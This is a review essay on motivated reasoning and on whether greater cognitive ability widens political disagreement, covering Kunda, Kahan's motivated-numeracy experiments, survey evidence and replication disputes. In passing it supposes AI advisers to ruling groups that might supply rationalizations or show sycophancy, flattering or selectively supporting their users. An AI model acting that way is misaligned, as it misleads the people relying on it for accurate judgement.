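# Motivated reasoning and whether greater cognitive ability deepens ideological commitment

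## What motivated reasoning is and what entrenchment would mean

Motivated reasoning is thinking steered towards a conclusion the thinker wants to reach. An example is a smoker who finds fault only with the studies that link tobacco to cancer. *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025), a review of the field, begins with Francis Bacon's complaint in 1620 that a mind once settled on an opinion bends everything else to fit it. Much of the modern research concerns politics, and a good part of that is about whether able thinkers are less prone to motivated reasoning or better at it.

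AI gives that dispute practical importance. Suppose a group holds power and a firm ideology, and its members can think far better than before because they have AI advisers, meaning AI systems they consult for facts, arguments or judgement before making up their minds. Would the group correct its errors or get better at defending them?

### Wanting the truth and wanting a particular answer

Most later work starts from the psychologist Ziva Kunda's *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), which distinguished two kinds of goal that people bring to a problem. Someone with an accuracy goal wants the correct conclusion, whatever it is, while someone with a directional goal wants a particular conclusion. On Kunda's account, both goals work by influencing which beliefs and rules of inference a person applies. People with an accuracy goal pick the ones that seem most appropriate, while people with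 a directional goal pick the ones most likely to produce the conclusion they want. Researchers now mostly keep the name "motivated reasoning" for cases where the directional goal dominates, though Hutmacher and colleagues point out that a person can have both goals at once, badly wanting to be right and also badly wanting a certain answer to be the right one.

The evidence Kunda reviewed suggests that accuracy goals help people reason better. People who expected to justify their judgements to others relied less on first impressions and ethnic stereotypes. But telling people they would have to justify their judgements made no difference if they had already seen the evidence. More effort also doesn't always improve thinking. In one experiment, people who expected to justify their predictions about someone gave more weight to irrelevant facts about that person.

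In Kunda's account, people with directional goals still cannot believe something merely because they want to. They try to build a justification that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and they draw the conclusion only if they succeed. A student who wants to expect good grades recalls past successes more readily than failures, perhaps adds a theory about why her personality suits academic work, and then feels that the facts led her to that conclusion. She does not notice that she searched only part of her memory, or that she would have searched a different part if she had wanted the opposite conclusion. Kunda, borrowing a phrase from other psychologists, calls this an "illusion of objectivity". If the student's record is bad enough, the search fails and she has to accept the unwelcome conclusion.

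Kunda suggests that the search may become lopsided simply because the wish determines which question people ask themselves. In one experiment she cites, people who were asked whether they were extraverted recalled more evidence of their extraversion, and rated themselves as more extraverted, than people who were asked whether they were introverted. If so, telling people to be fair should have little effect. In another experiment, people judged research more harshly when it contradicted their views, and an instruction to be objective and unbiased did not change this. The bias disappeared when the experimenters asked people to consider how they would have judged the same study if it had found the opposite.

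Kunda concluded that motivation causes the bias, while the beliefs and rules available to a person determine how large it is. An able person has more material for building a justification, but should also be quicker to see when a justification is bad and would not persuade a dispassionate observer. Kunda's 1990 account does not settle which effect is larger.

### Loyalty to a group as the goal

In politics the directional goal is often membership. Identity-protective cognition is motivated reasoning whose purpose is to keep the beliefs that mark a person as belonging to a valued group. Its best-known theorist is the legal scholar Dan Kahan, and Kahan (2016), in *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 1*, defines it with the help of Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence:

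prior odds × likelihood ratio = posterior odds

The likelihood ratio is the weight of the evidence. A ratio of 3 means that the evidence fits the hypothesis three times as well as it fits the alternative. People can use Bayes' theorem to update their beliefs with this ratio, but they have to estimate the ratio themselves. A truth-seeker bases it on the quality of the evidence, while someone with confirmation bias bases it on what they already believe. In identity-protective cognition, people base it on how crediting the evidence would affect their agreement with their group.

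Kahan illustrates this with an experiment in which members of the public judged whether a highly credentialed scientist was an expert on global warming, nuclear waste or gun control. Half read that the scientist considered the risk high, and half read that he considered it low, with the same credentials in both cases. Their judgements depended heavily on whether his position matched the usual one among people who shared their cultural outlook.

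Kahan (2016), in *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 2*, argues that motivated reasoning is rational for the individual, even though it looks like a failure of reason. One voter's mistake about climate change affects neither the climate nor the law, so it does the voter no harm. Open disagreement with friends, relatives and workmates may do a great deal of harm, because the voter depends on them for emotional and material support. It therefore makes sense for the voter to read the evidence in whatever way preserves these relationships, and for anyone good at careful reasoning to use that skill for the same purpose. But when everyone reasons this way, the public as a whole suffers because it cannot agree on facts that it needs.

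This argument about incentives is persuasive, but it shows only that the habit would benefit able people, not that they have it. It also assumes that the believer's errors have no consequences, and Kahan accepts that the same people have real stakes in being right as parents, as professionals and when they are trying to make money. The assumption is false for a ruling group, since a minister's mistake about a harvest or a war does change policy. The claim that dissent carries a social penalty may well apply with more force to such a group, if dissent inside a ruling party ends a career and not just some friendships.

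### Three predictions about ability

Researchers have measured "ability" as numeracy (skill with quantitative information), education, scientific or political knowledge, and cognitive reflection. The umbrella term *cognitive sophistication* covers all of these. Cognitive reflection is the tendency to check and override a tempting wrong answer, and researchers usually measure it with the Cognitive Reflection Test, a handful of short puzzles.

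Kahan predicts that cognitive ability amplifies bias. In an experiment he describes, Americans took the Cognitive Reflection Test and then judged whether it was a good measure of open-mindedness. Some had read that people who accept climate change score higher on it, and others had read that sceptics do. Each political side thought better of the test when the reported result favoured its own position on climate, and the effect was strongest among the people with the highest scores. Kahan, Peters and colleagues call the version of the hypothesis that concerns skill with numbers "motivated numeracy" in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*.

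The opposite prediction is that greater cognitive ability makes people more accurate, in politics as elsewhere. *Lazy, not biased* (Pennycook and Rand, 2019) tested the two predictions by asking 3,446 online workers to judge news headlines. People with higher cognitive reflection were less likely to believe fabricated headlines, including those that suited their own side. A fair objection is that fabricated news is often too absurd for even a clever partisan to rationalize. *Beyond "fake news"* (Ross, Rand and Pennycook, 2021) therefore added slanted headlines about real events. Among 1,973 Americans, it found no sign that more reflective people were more likely to accept headlines slanted toward their own side as accurate and unbiased.

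The psychologist Keith Stanovich has defended a third position, that clever people favour their own side about as much as everybody else does.

Recent evidence does not favour amplification. *Mind over bias* (Borghi, Tappin and colleagues, 2026), a pre-registered study of 504 people in the United Kingdom, found that people favoured news that suited their motives, but that this tendency was probably only weakly linked to cognitive reflection. On political topics, greater reflection was more likely to be associated with less motivated reasoning than with more.

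Greater ability can also improve accuracy without changing bias. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, gave a large representative sample of Americans a table of policy results to interpret. More numerate participants read it more accurately whether or not they liked the answer. Participants did better when the answer suited their politics, but the size of this advantage did not depend on numeracy. Part of the disagreement is therefore about what researchers chose to measure.

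### Four outcomes that are easy to confuse

Studies in this field report on at least four things:

- accuracy, or how close a belief is to the truth;
- the gap between camps, whose widening is polarization;
- certainty, or how sure people are;
- response to new evidence, or how far a belief moves when people see something that bears on it.

"Entrenchment" can mean that a conviction becomes more extreme, more certain, or harder to change with contrary evidence. One of these can happen without the others, and what people say about a piece of evidence is a poor guide to how much it changes their beliefs. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Bayesian or biased?*, describe an earlier experiment by Kunda in which women who drank a lot of coffee read research linking heavy coffee drinking in women to a disease. They rated the research more negatively than men and lighter drinkers did, but they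 also substantially raised their estimates of their own risk, so the ratings alone would have wrongly suggested that the research had not changed their beliefs.

The gap between camps is misleading in a different way, because it can be wider among people who read the evidence correctly. Suppose a policy works. Its supporters initially put the chance that it does at 50% (odds of 1 to 1), and its sceptics at 10% (odds of 1 to 9). A statistical report then presents data that are three times as likely if the policy works as if it doesn't. The less numerate members of both camps can't interpret the report and keep their original estimates, which are 40 points apart. The more numerate read it correctly and multiply their odds by three, so supporters arrive at 75% (3 to 1) and sceptics at 25% (3 to 9), which are 50 points apart.

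So both camps are closer to the truth among the more numerate, and the gap between them is 50 points, compared with 40 among the less numerate. Nobody in the example has reasoned with any bias. The table extends the example to readers who can learn even more from the evidence.

| Weight a reader extracts (likelihood ratio) | Supporters' belief that the policy works | Sceptics' belief that it works | Gap |
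|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (cannot read the report) | 50% | 10% | 40 points |
| 3 | 75% | 25% | 50 points |
| 9 | 90% | 50% | 40 points |
| 81 | 99% | 90% | 9 points |

The gap widens and then closes. A survey of people in the first two rows would correctly show that polarization rises with numeracy, but those people would be fair-minded and partway to agreement. Certainty follows a different pattern. At a ratio of 3, the supporters have become surer of their view, while the sceptics have gone from 90% sure that the policy fails to 75% sure.

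Bias would appear in the weight each camp gives the report. If numerate sceptics gave it a ratio of 1 while numerate supporters gave it 3, the camps would end at 10% and 75%, a gap of 65 points. A researcher who sees only the final gap cannot tell this case from one in which both camps gave the report the same weight but began further apart.

Kahan makes much the same point against careless experiments, using an example of six imaginary people who all give a climate study a weight of 3. Two of the three Republicans had already read the study, so it doesn't change their beliefs. The average gap between Republicans and Democrats grows from about 38 points to 55, even though all six give the study the same weight. To find bias, a researcher has to know what people believed beforehand and how much the evidence should have changed those beliefs. Even then the results may be mixed. Tappin and colleagues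 note that more able people could in principle hold beliefs closer to what the evidence warrants and still show a larger difference between their responses to welcome and unwelcome news.

### Able people and people who get help

The studies that test the three predictions about ability against each other compare more able people with less able people. Ability in this sense is a trait, and people who score well on a numeracy test may also have had more schooling, read more political news and heard more of their own side's arguments. If they disagree more sharply with their opponents, any of these differences could be the reason. In an intervention, the experimenter instead changes how much or how well a person reasons, usually by assigning people to conditions at random, and observes what happens to the belief.

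Numerate partisans might be more polarized than others because of what they have read over twenty years, even if an extra hour of careful thought would make any one of them more moderate. Ross and colleagues cite experiments that intervened in how people reasoned, in which time pressure, a distracting task or an instruction to rely on emotion made people believe more fabricated headlines, whichever party the headlines favoured. Kunda's example of people who imagined the opposite result is also an intervention.

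Giving a ruling group AI advisers would help its members reason without changing their temperament, schooling or friends. Studies that manipulate reasoning are therefore more direct evidence of the effect than surveys that compare numerate and innumerate people. The match is still imperfect, because a manipulation such as time pressure reduces the effort people put into reasoning, while an adviser would give them facts and arguments they never had.

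Williams (2022), in *The marketplace of rationalizations*, starts from a limit similar to the one Kunda described, that people can only bring themselves to believe what they can find rationalizations for. He argues that wherever many people want the same belief, a market emerges to supply the rationalizations. A ruler who had failed to find a justification could get one from an AI adviser in seconds, at almost no cost. The adviser could also act as the dispassionate observer whom Kunda's reasoner only imagines, and point out that the justification does not hold. Which of these it does will depend a good deal on its sycophancy, the tendency of an AI system to agree with, flatter or selectively support its user.

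## Science knowledge and disagreement in opinion surveys

Much of the evidence offered that greater cognitive ability widens political disagreement comes from opinion surveys. The surveys can identify the subjects that divide informed people most, but they are poorly suited to explaining the division.

### Climate change and nuclear power

In *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy on perceived climate change risks*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012) tested the common explanation that the public is indifferent to climate change because people know too little science and are too bad with numbers to see the danger. If so, concern should rise with science literacy and numeracy. And if people rely on their group's opinion only because they cannot follow the science, members of opposing groups who can follow it should disagree less than those who cannot.

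In January 2010 a polling firm put the researchers' questions to a representative sample of 1,540 American adults. Participants rated the risk that climate change poses to human health, safety or prosperity on a scale from 0 to 10. Eight questions on basic physics and biology measured science literacy, and fourteen problems measured numeracy. In one of the harder problems, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Only 12% of participants worked out that the ball costs five cents. The researchers combined the two tests into one score.

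The researchers grouped people by cultural outlook instead of party. "Hierarchical individualists" accept social rank and dislike government interference, while "egalitarian communitarians" want more equality and more collective provision for people's needs. The average member of each group was a political independent, leaning Republican in the first group and Democratic in the second.

Concern about climate change fell very slightly as science literacy (a correlation of −0.05) and numeracy (−0.09) rose, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 a perfect one. Outlook mattered far more, with egalitarian communitarians putting the risk at 7.4 on average and hierarchical individualists at 3.15. This gap was wider among people with higher test scores, because concern rose a little with ability among egalitarian communitarians (a correlation of 0.08) and fell a little among hierarchical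 individualists (−0.12).

The gap between the two outlooks widened only slightly as test scores rose. The published regression coefficients imply a gap of about 4.7 points among people one standard deviation below the average score and about 5.6 points among people one standard deviation above it. Most of the disagreement was therefore already present among people who knew little science. Outlook and test scores together accounted for 30% of the variation in perceived risk, and allowing the effect of outlook to grow with test scores raised this to 31%.

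The gap over nuclear power also widened with ability. Higher scorers in both groups worried less about it, but the drop was steeper among hierarchical individualists. A gap can widen this way without bias, as with the supporters and sceptics who read the same policy report. The climate change result is more suggestive of bias because the groups moved in opposite directions. Kahan and colleagues suggested that able people are better at finding evidence for their group's position and explaining away evidence against it. They called this interpretation provisional and asked for experiments to test it.

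Able people can also be more divided without being worse informed as a whole. *Understanding factual belief polarization* cites surveys in which highly educated citizens were less likely to reject the scientific consensus on climate change, even though political ideology predicted their views most strongly.

### Which subjects divide informed people

Drummond and Fischhoff (2017), in *Individuals with greater science literacy and education have more polarized beliefs*, examined beliefs about six topics in the 2006 and 2010 rounds of the General Social Survey, which questions a representative sample of Americans. They measured ability by highest level of education, by whether a person had taken science courses at both school and college, and by a science literacy test. For each measure, they tested whether political conservatism or religious fundamentalism predicted beliefs more strongly among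 people who scored higher. The table shows where it did, at their significance threshold of p < 0.01.

| Subject | More education | More science courses | Higher science literacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stem cell research | Wider by politics and religion | Wider by politics | Wider by politics and religion |
| The Big Bang | Wider by politics and religion | Wider by politics and religion | No clear change |
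| Human evolution | Wider by politics and religion | Wider by politics and religion | Wider by politics |
| Climate change | No clear change | Wider by politics | Wider by politics |
| Nanotechnology | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |
| Genetically modified food | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |

The climate results come from only 141 people. The survey tested knowledge of only one climate-related subject, the polar regions, and greater knowledge of it was not associated with a wider gap. On evolution, people with higher science literacy were on average more likely to accept the scientific account, and they were also more politically divided.

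Nanotechnology and genetically modified food were also controversial, but neither had become a marker of party or faith. Religious fundamentalists were less likely than others to accept the evidence on nanotechnology, but this difference was no larger among educated people. Earlier findings were different. *Understanding Public Opinion in Debates over Biomedical Research* (2014) lists nanotechnology among the subjects on which researchers had found that disagreement between groups was greatest among knowledgeable people.

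Researchers who mostly study famously divisive subjects will overestimate how common the pattern is. In *Science beliefs, political ideology, and cognitive sophistication*, Pennycook, Bago and McPhetres (2022) therefore wrote 17 statements on subjects including climate change, evolution, vaccines, nuclear power, homeopathy and essential oils. A separate group had judged every subject politically divisive. Two samples of Americans, of 691 and 1,018 people, then said how much they agreed with each statement.

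People disagreed about most of the statements, but mostly not along party lines. Opinions on only two subjects, climate change and the ambiguity of biological sex, had a correlation above 0.2 with political ideology or party in both samples.

The measure of cognitive sophistication combined cognitive reflection, openness to contrary evidence and resistance to impressive-sounding nonsense. The researchers tested whether higher scorers were more likely to take the pro-science side on each of 17 statements, separately for two parties in two samples, making 68 comparisons. Higher scorers were more likely to do so in 40 comparisons and less likely in six, with no clear relationship in the other 22. Three of the six involved the statement that some transgender people later transition back, which is literally true but could be read as meaning that many do.

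As scores rose, Democrats' and Republicans' views moved in opposite directions on only three subjects (climate change, evolution and the Big Bang), and only in the larger sample. The correlation between cognitive sophistication and belief in global warming in that sample was 0.40 among Democrats and −0.16 among Republicans, compared with 0.30 and −0.04 in the smaller sample. The larger sample included 453 people who had failed an attention check. The researchers had originally planned to exclude them but report that keeping them made little difference to the correlations.

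Pennycook and colleagues count only movement in opposite directions as good evidence that ability amplifies bias. This standard seems too strict. If ability helped Republicans follow the evidence on climate change and helped them equally to explain it away, the two effects would cancel, leaving a correlation near zero, which is roughly what the smaller sample showed.

By a looser test, which counts any difference between the parties in how ability relates to belief, 12 of the 17 subjects qualify. But some of these differences look like noise. The parties do not disagree about acupuncture, yet ability went with scepticism about it only among Democrats in one sample and only among Republicans in the other. The true count is probably between three and 12.

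### A new subject becomes political

During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers could follow a subject as it became more political and compare countries facing the same virus. Pennycook, McPhetres and colleagues (2021), in *Beliefs About COVID-19 in Canada, the United Kingdom, and the United States*, surveyed people in all three countries in March 2020 and ran further surveys in Britain and the United States that December. Their measure of ability combined science knowledge, numeracy, cognitive reflection and resistance to impressive-sounding nonsense.

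In March, conservatives in each of the three countries believed more falsehoods about the virus than liberals did. People with higher ability scores believed fewer, and this was equally true of liberals and conservatives. The political gap did not widen with ability in any of the countries.

By December, Americans had become much more divided. The correlation between conservatism and false beliefs had risen from 0.31 to 0.51, compared with a rise from 0.14 to 0.21 in Britain. The researchers now found that partisan differences in the United States widened somewhat with ability. Strong Democrats with higher scores saw more risk in the virus (a correlation of 0.32), while among strong Republicans there was no clear relationship (−0.07). Higher scorers in both parties still held fewer false beliefs, but the link was weaker among strong Republicans (−0.21) than among strong Democrats (−0.43).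 Higher scorers were also more willing to get vaccinated, with no clear difference by party.

Much of the apparent change between March and December may come from measuring party loyalty better, rather than from ability beginning to divide Americans once the pandemic became political. The December survey added 14 questions about how strongly people identified with their party, and the clearest signs that the divide widened with ability came from this new measure. On the simpler measure of ideology used in March, the estimated widening in perceived risk was the same size in both months, and there was still none in false beliefs. The December estimate was clearly larger only for precautions such as wearing masks.

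The other surveys were American, and Drummond and Fischhoff caution that their own results may not hold elsewhere, so evidence from other countries matters. The British and Canadian results from March suggest that people with greater cognitive ability do not necessarily divide more sharply along political lines, though these results concern one subject early in its history.

### Why a survey cannot show motivated reasoning

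A survey does not show how people weighed evidence when forming their beliefs, and several processes other than motivated reasoning would produce the same pattern.

Drummond and Fischhoff suggest that educated people are more likely to notice when their party or church has taken a position, and so to know what they are expected to think or say. Someone could adopt her party's view of stem cell research in this way without being skilled at twisting evidence. This would explain why education did not widen the gap over genetically modified food, on which the parties had not taken clear sides. But identity-protective cognition predicts the same result, since people don't need to defend a position their group does not hold, so the finding does not favour either explanation.

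Another possible explanation is that education increases people's confidence faster than their knowledge, which would lead educated people on both sides to take more extreme positions. Drummond and Fischhoff point to earlier studies that found wider gaps among people who merely believed they knew a lot. Overconfidence explains this finding more easily than reasoning skill does.

Informed people may also follow different news. In the December survey of Americans, trust in conservative and in liberal news outlets each predicted false beliefs about COVID-19 much better than party identification did. When Pennycook and colleagues controlled for this trust, the widening of the partisan gap with ability was no longer statistically significant for false beliefs or precautions, though it remained for perceived risk. But the estimate for false beliefs fell only from 0.11 to 0.08, so news sources probably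 explain only part of the widening. The analysis was exploratory, and the researchers acknowledge that party and media trust are hard to separate in the United States.

An AI adviser that draws on a wider range of sources could bring able partisans closer together if they disagree because they have read different things. But if they have seen the same facts and discounted them, more facts may not help.

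Choosing a news source can be a form of motivated reasoning. *Motivated Reasoning and Political Polarization in Opinions about Extreme Weather* (Bayes, Druckman and Molden, 2026) describes an experiment in which people saw headlines on an imitation Google page while researchers tracked what they read. When articles on other subjects were available, conservative Republicans avoided the one on climate change more than liberal Democrats did. If partisans choose their news this way, adjusting for news sources removes some of the motivated reasoning the researcher is trying to detect. However, the experiment does not show that partisans with greater cognitive ability are more selective.

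Ignorance of the scientific view also does not fully explain disagreement over climate change. Bayes and colleagues cite a study in which 72% of strong Republicans recognized that scientists believe humans are causing climate change, but only 36% believed it themselves. R&D World's *Climate science literacy unrelated to public acceptance of human caused global warming* reports a later study by Kahan, which found that people with high general science literacy did best on a test of climate science but were more divided by politics over whether humans are responsible. These people had learned what scientists say, but the results do not show why some of them rejected it. They might have reasoned their way out of an unwelcome conclusion, distrusted scientists from the start, or given the answer expected of their political side.

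### Watching people respond to evidence

Researchers can separate these explanations only by giving people evidence and observing what they do with it. Fischer, Huff and Said (2022) did this in a national study of Americans, *Polarized climate change beliefs*. As in earlier surveys, science-literate people were the most divided over climate change. But when participants interpreted climate evidence and repeatedly updated their beliefs, the researchers found little support for the idea that science literacy drives motivated reasoning. The survey pattern can therefore appear without much sign of the motivated reasoning that is supposed to cause it.

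Most people in such studies do not become more extreme. In *Contested science*, 11.9% of participants who saw evidence on climate change ended up with a stronger version of their initial belief, and 8.8% did so on nanotechnology. These figures may overstate bias, since good evidence can justifiably make someone more certain. People with better insight into their own interpretation of the evidence were less likely to strengthen their initial belief.

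Pennycook and colleagues tried to increase political motivation directly. In two experiments, with 808 and 911 Americans in the final analyses, participants read six arguments about climate change. Three argued that humans are responsible for it or that it is dangerous, and three argued against these claims. Participants rated their agreement with each argument from 0 to 100 and took the Cognitive Reflection Test. The researchers told half of them to view the information "through a political lens" and to expect questions about their party. If reflective people use their ability to protect their political identity, this instruction should have widened the partisan gap most among them.

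Without the instruction, reflective people favoured congenial arguments more strongly than less reflective people did, as Kahan's theory predicts. In the second experiment, the gap in agreement between congenial and uncongenial arguments was about 32 points larger for people who solved every puzzle than for people who solved none. With the instruction, this figure fell to about 5 points, because less reflective people became more partisan and reflective people, if anything, became less so. The first experiment showed a similar but weaker pattern, which was not quite statistically significant.

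The result without the instruction has several possible explanations, including that reflective people had stronger prior beliefs about the climate. The effect of the instruction is harder to fit with Kahan's theory. If reflective people already read climate arguments politically without being asked, as a defender could reply, their partisanship should have stayed the same, but it shrank. The researchers suggest that the instruction may have drawn people's attention to their own bias, which they then suppressed. If so, it worked somewhat like the exercise in Kunda's review that made people fairer by asking them to imagine the opposite result. We could then learn little from it about ordinary political loyalty, when nobody has pointed out that it might be affecting people's judgement.

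## The gun-control table experiment and the attempts to repeat it

Kahan and colleagues tested for motivated reasoning with a table of four numbers that supports only one conclusion. They told some participants that the numbers came from a skin cream trial and others that the same numbers were the results of a ban on carrying concealed handguns. If people do well on the skin cream version and badly on the handgun version, the politics of gun control is a likely reason, because the arithmetic is identical.

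Kahan and colleagues introduced the idea of motivated numeracy in this study, which they first posted online in 2013. According to Stagnaro and colleagues, researchers often describe the study as the strongest evidence that good reasoners use their skill to defend their own side.

### Why the table is hard to read

In one skin-cream version, participants learned that researchers had given a new cream to some patients with a rash and not to others. Two weeks later the researchers counted how many in each group had got better or worse.

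| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 |

The figure of 223 is far larger than the others, and two shortcuts based on it lead readers to conclude that the cream works. Readers may look only at the top row, where 223 patients got better and 75 got worse, and ignore how patients fared without the cream. Or they may look only at the left-hand column, where 223 patients got better with the cream and 107 without it, and ignore that more than twice as many patients used the cream as went without.

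The right method is to compare proportions. Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2020), in *Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample*, set out the sums:

- with the cream, 223 ÷ (223 + 75) = 223 ÷ 298 = 74.8% got better;
- without the cream, 107 ÷ (107 + 21) = 107 ÷ 128 = 83.6% got better.

Patients were therefore more likely to recover without the cream.

Kahan and colleagues chose the numbers so that both shortcuts would give the wrong answer. They also made a version with the column headings swapped, so that 223 became the number of treated patients who got worse. In that version the cream helped, but both shortcuts make it look harmful. 25.2% of the treated patients got better, compared with 16.4% of the untreated.

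In the gun-control versions, the rows were cities that had recently banned concealed handguns and cities that had not. The columns gave the number of cities where crime fell and the number where it rose over the next year. When the 223 is in the column for falling crime, both shortcuts suggest that the ban reduced crime, which the researchers expected liberal Democrats to favour. But crime fell in 74.8% of the cities with a ban and 83.6% of the cities without one, so the correct answer is the one conservative Republicans would prefer. Swapping the column headings reverses which side each answer suits.

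Kahan's theory predicts that people will make the effort to compare proportions mainly when they dislike the answer they get from shortcuts. If the ban appears at first to have reduced crime, a numerate Republican will look harder and discover that it didn't, while a numerate Democrat will accept the easy answer. Less numerate people will often go wrong either way, since even those who look harder may not find the right comparison. Numeracy should therefore help mainly when people welcome the correct answer.

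Kahan and colleagues call the lack-of-skill explanation from the climate survey the "science comprehension thesis". It predicts instead that the most numerate people on each side will come closest to agreeing about what the table shows.

### The original result

The polling firm YouGov recruited 1,111 American adults in the spring of 2013, and each saw one of the four versions. Participants also took a numeracy test. The average score was 3.7, and the best participants got between seven and nine answers right. The researchers combined party and ideology into a single scale running from liberal Democrat to conservative Republican.

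Overall, 59% of participants chose the wrong answer, more than the 50% expected from guessing. Even among the more numerate half, only 48% read the skin-cream table correctly, and only the top tenth in numeracy reached 75%. With the gun-control table, only 57% of the top tenth answered correctly.

To see how politics and skill combined, the researchers used a statistical model to compare people who had seven correct answers on the numeracy test with people who had three. This is how many percentage points more likely the more numerate people were to read the gun-control table correctly:

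| | Correct answer was congenial | Correct answer was uncongenial |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal Democrats | 32 | 11 |
| Conservative Republicans | 21 | 3 |

These figures have margins of error of 16 to 20 points, so the advantage may be zero when the correct answer went against people's own side. People whose side the correct answer favoured were more accurate than their opponents, by 25 points among the less numerate and 45 points among the more numerate. With the skin-cream table, the two sides did not differ meaningfully at either level of numeracy.

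Numerate people correctly read tables that supported their own side more often than less numerate people did. Participants were therefore not simply ticking their side's answer without looking at the numbers, because that would have made both groups equally accurate on those tables.

The central estimate is imprecise, though. The gap grew by 20 points, from 25 to 45, with a margin of error of 16 points, so the true increase could plausibly be as small as 4 points or as large as 36. The sample also included few highly numerate people. About a tenth scored seven or more, or roughly 110 people spread over four versions of the table.

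Kahan and colleagues were surprised that people of average politics and numeracy were 26 points more likely to read the gun-control table correctly when it showed crime rising under the ban. They suggest that many people on both sides expected such a ban to fail. If so, participants' readings depended on what they already believed about guns as well as on which side they were on.

### Bias, and bias that grows with numeracy

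Researchers have used the phrase "motivated numeracy effect" for two different findings. The first is that people read the table correctly more often when the correct answer suits their side. The second is that this bias is larger among more numerate people. Only the second finding supports the view that greater ability makes political disagreement worse.

Amplification can be described as numeracy helping less with uncongenial data or as the gap between the camps growing with numeracy. In this experiment, these are the same claim when accuracy is measured in percentage points. The gap is accuracy on congenial tables minus accuracy on uncongenial ones, so it grows exactly when numeracy helps more with the congenial tables. In the original study, high numeracy raised accuracy by an average of 26.5 points when the answer was congenial and 7 points when it was not. The difference is 19.5 points,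 which matches the 20-point widening of the gap, apart from rounding.

Connor and colleagues recruited 746 people, most of them British, through an online research platform. Instead of gun control, they used a fictional policy of stricter entry checks, intended to reduce radicalization among immigrants. They measured political outlook on two scales, one running from egalitarian to hierarchical and the other from collectivist to individualist. When they left numeracy out of the analysis, people with opposing outlooks did better on opposite versions of the immigration table (p = 0.03 on one scale and p = 0.04 on the other). They found no sign that this bias grew with numeracy (p = 0.72 and p = 0.87). In their summary, they nevertheless say they reproduced the motivated numeracy effect, because they use the phrase for the bias alone.

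Their study was a weak test of amplification. They had planned for 1,600 participants but could afford fewer than half. Their numeracy test had seven questions, and the average score was 5.37, so it could not separate good reasoners from very good ones. People who scored above average read the table correctly 46% of the time, compared with 40% for the rest. Because the numeracy test barely predicted who could read the table, it was unlikely to reveal who read it selectively. Every participant had also just spent ten minutes researching medicine or immigration policy online, which may have changed how they approached the task.

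### Successes and failures before 2023

In 2020, Connor and colleagues listed four successful attempts to repeat the original result. Three years later, Stagnaro and colleagues listed one success by an independent team, six failures and three mixed results. The only success on both lists is *I'll see it when I believe it*, by Nurse and Grant (2020), who gave 504 Australians a table about climate change. Connor and colleagues also counted a replication by Kahan and his co-author Ellen Peters, one by Washburn and Skitka (2018) that covered subjects such as health care and nuclear power, and three experiments on gun laws by Khanna and Sood (2018).

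The lists may differ partly because the name "motivated numeracy effect" is ambiguous. Connor and colleagues counted their own result as reproducing the effect even though numeracy played no part in it, so some of the successes they credit to others may also have shown bias without showing that greater numeracy increases it.

Papers also disagree about the results of *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021), by Emil Persson and four colleagues. Stagnaro and colleagues classed them as mixed. *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?*, a philosophical paper, lists the replication among the studies that did not find the effect and calls the science "hardly settled". In *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, Maguire, Persson and colleagues (2022) also say that the replication did not find the effect. Their description deserves some weight because three of them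 had worked on it.

Maguire and colleagues ran their own experiment in the last days of October 2020, just before a presidential election, when Americans were divided over the pandemic. Each of the 1,500 participants read a skin-cream table and one table about COVID-19. Four of the COVID-19 tables dealt with partisan subjects: lockdowns, face masks, vaccine side effects, and hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that Donald Trump had promoted as a treatment. The researchers predicted that Democrats and Republicans would each do better when the correct answer suited their politics. The differences between the parties were small and statistically insignificant on every subject, and numeracy did not change this.

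This result is stronger evidence against the bias than against amplification. If partisans show no bias on average, there is little for numeracy to amplify, so the experiment cannot show what numeracy does where a bias exists. But it does show that the parties can disagree sharply on a subject without partisans misreading data about it. A fifth table, on whether a dry cough was more common with COVID-19 than with flu, had no obvious political meaning. Its two versions had opposite correct answers, yet an average of 86% of participants across them answered that the cough was more common with COVID-19. People can evidently misread a table because of what they expect to see, even without a political motive.

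Another of the six failures came from an experiment that varied the difficulty of the tables. Participants favoured congenial answers even when the arithmetic was easy, and numerate people did so about as much as anyone else. However, comparing the two numbers in the top row always gave the correct answer, so numerate people never faced the choice that Kahan's prediction depends on, between a comfortable shortcut and a laborious calculation.

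### The argument over samples

Ballarini and Sloman (2017) stated in the abstract of *Reasons and the “Motivated Numeracy Effect”* that they had failed to replicate the effect. Kahan and Peters replied the same year in the Cultural Cognition Project's *Rumors of the “Non-Replication” of the “Motivated Numeracy Effect” are Greatly Exaggerated*. They argued that Ballarini and Sloman's study lacked statistical power, and they reported their own successful replication with 1,596 participants.

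Statistical power is the chance that a study will detect an effect that exists. A reader's comment on *Failure of failure to replicate*, a 2018 post about the dispute on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, gives a classroom example in which two researchers find effects of almost exactly the same size. The first tests 60 people and gets p = 0.03. The second tests 20, gets p = 0.25 and announces a failure to replicate, although 20 people were too few to distinguish the effect from chance.

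The objection was fair in this case. In a 2017 guest post on the Cultural Cognition Project's website, Mark Brandt pointed out that Ballarini and Sloman had tested 66 students, of whom 1% were conservative, which must mean one person. They had given each student several tables to make up for the small sample. Brandt explained that this helps when comparing tables but does little when comparing numerate with innumerate people or left with right. In emails that Gelman's post reproduces, Sloman first agreed that he and Ballarini had not failed to replicate any specific study of Kahan's, but later stood by the claim of a failed replication. Gelman sided with Kahan.

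Most later studies had hundreds of participants or more than a thousand, so lack of statistical power became a less convincing explanation for their failures to repeat the result. But Kahan and Peters also argued that a proper test needs a sample that reflects the range of ordinary Americans. Students and online volunteers may include too few conservatives or too few people who are bad with numbers.

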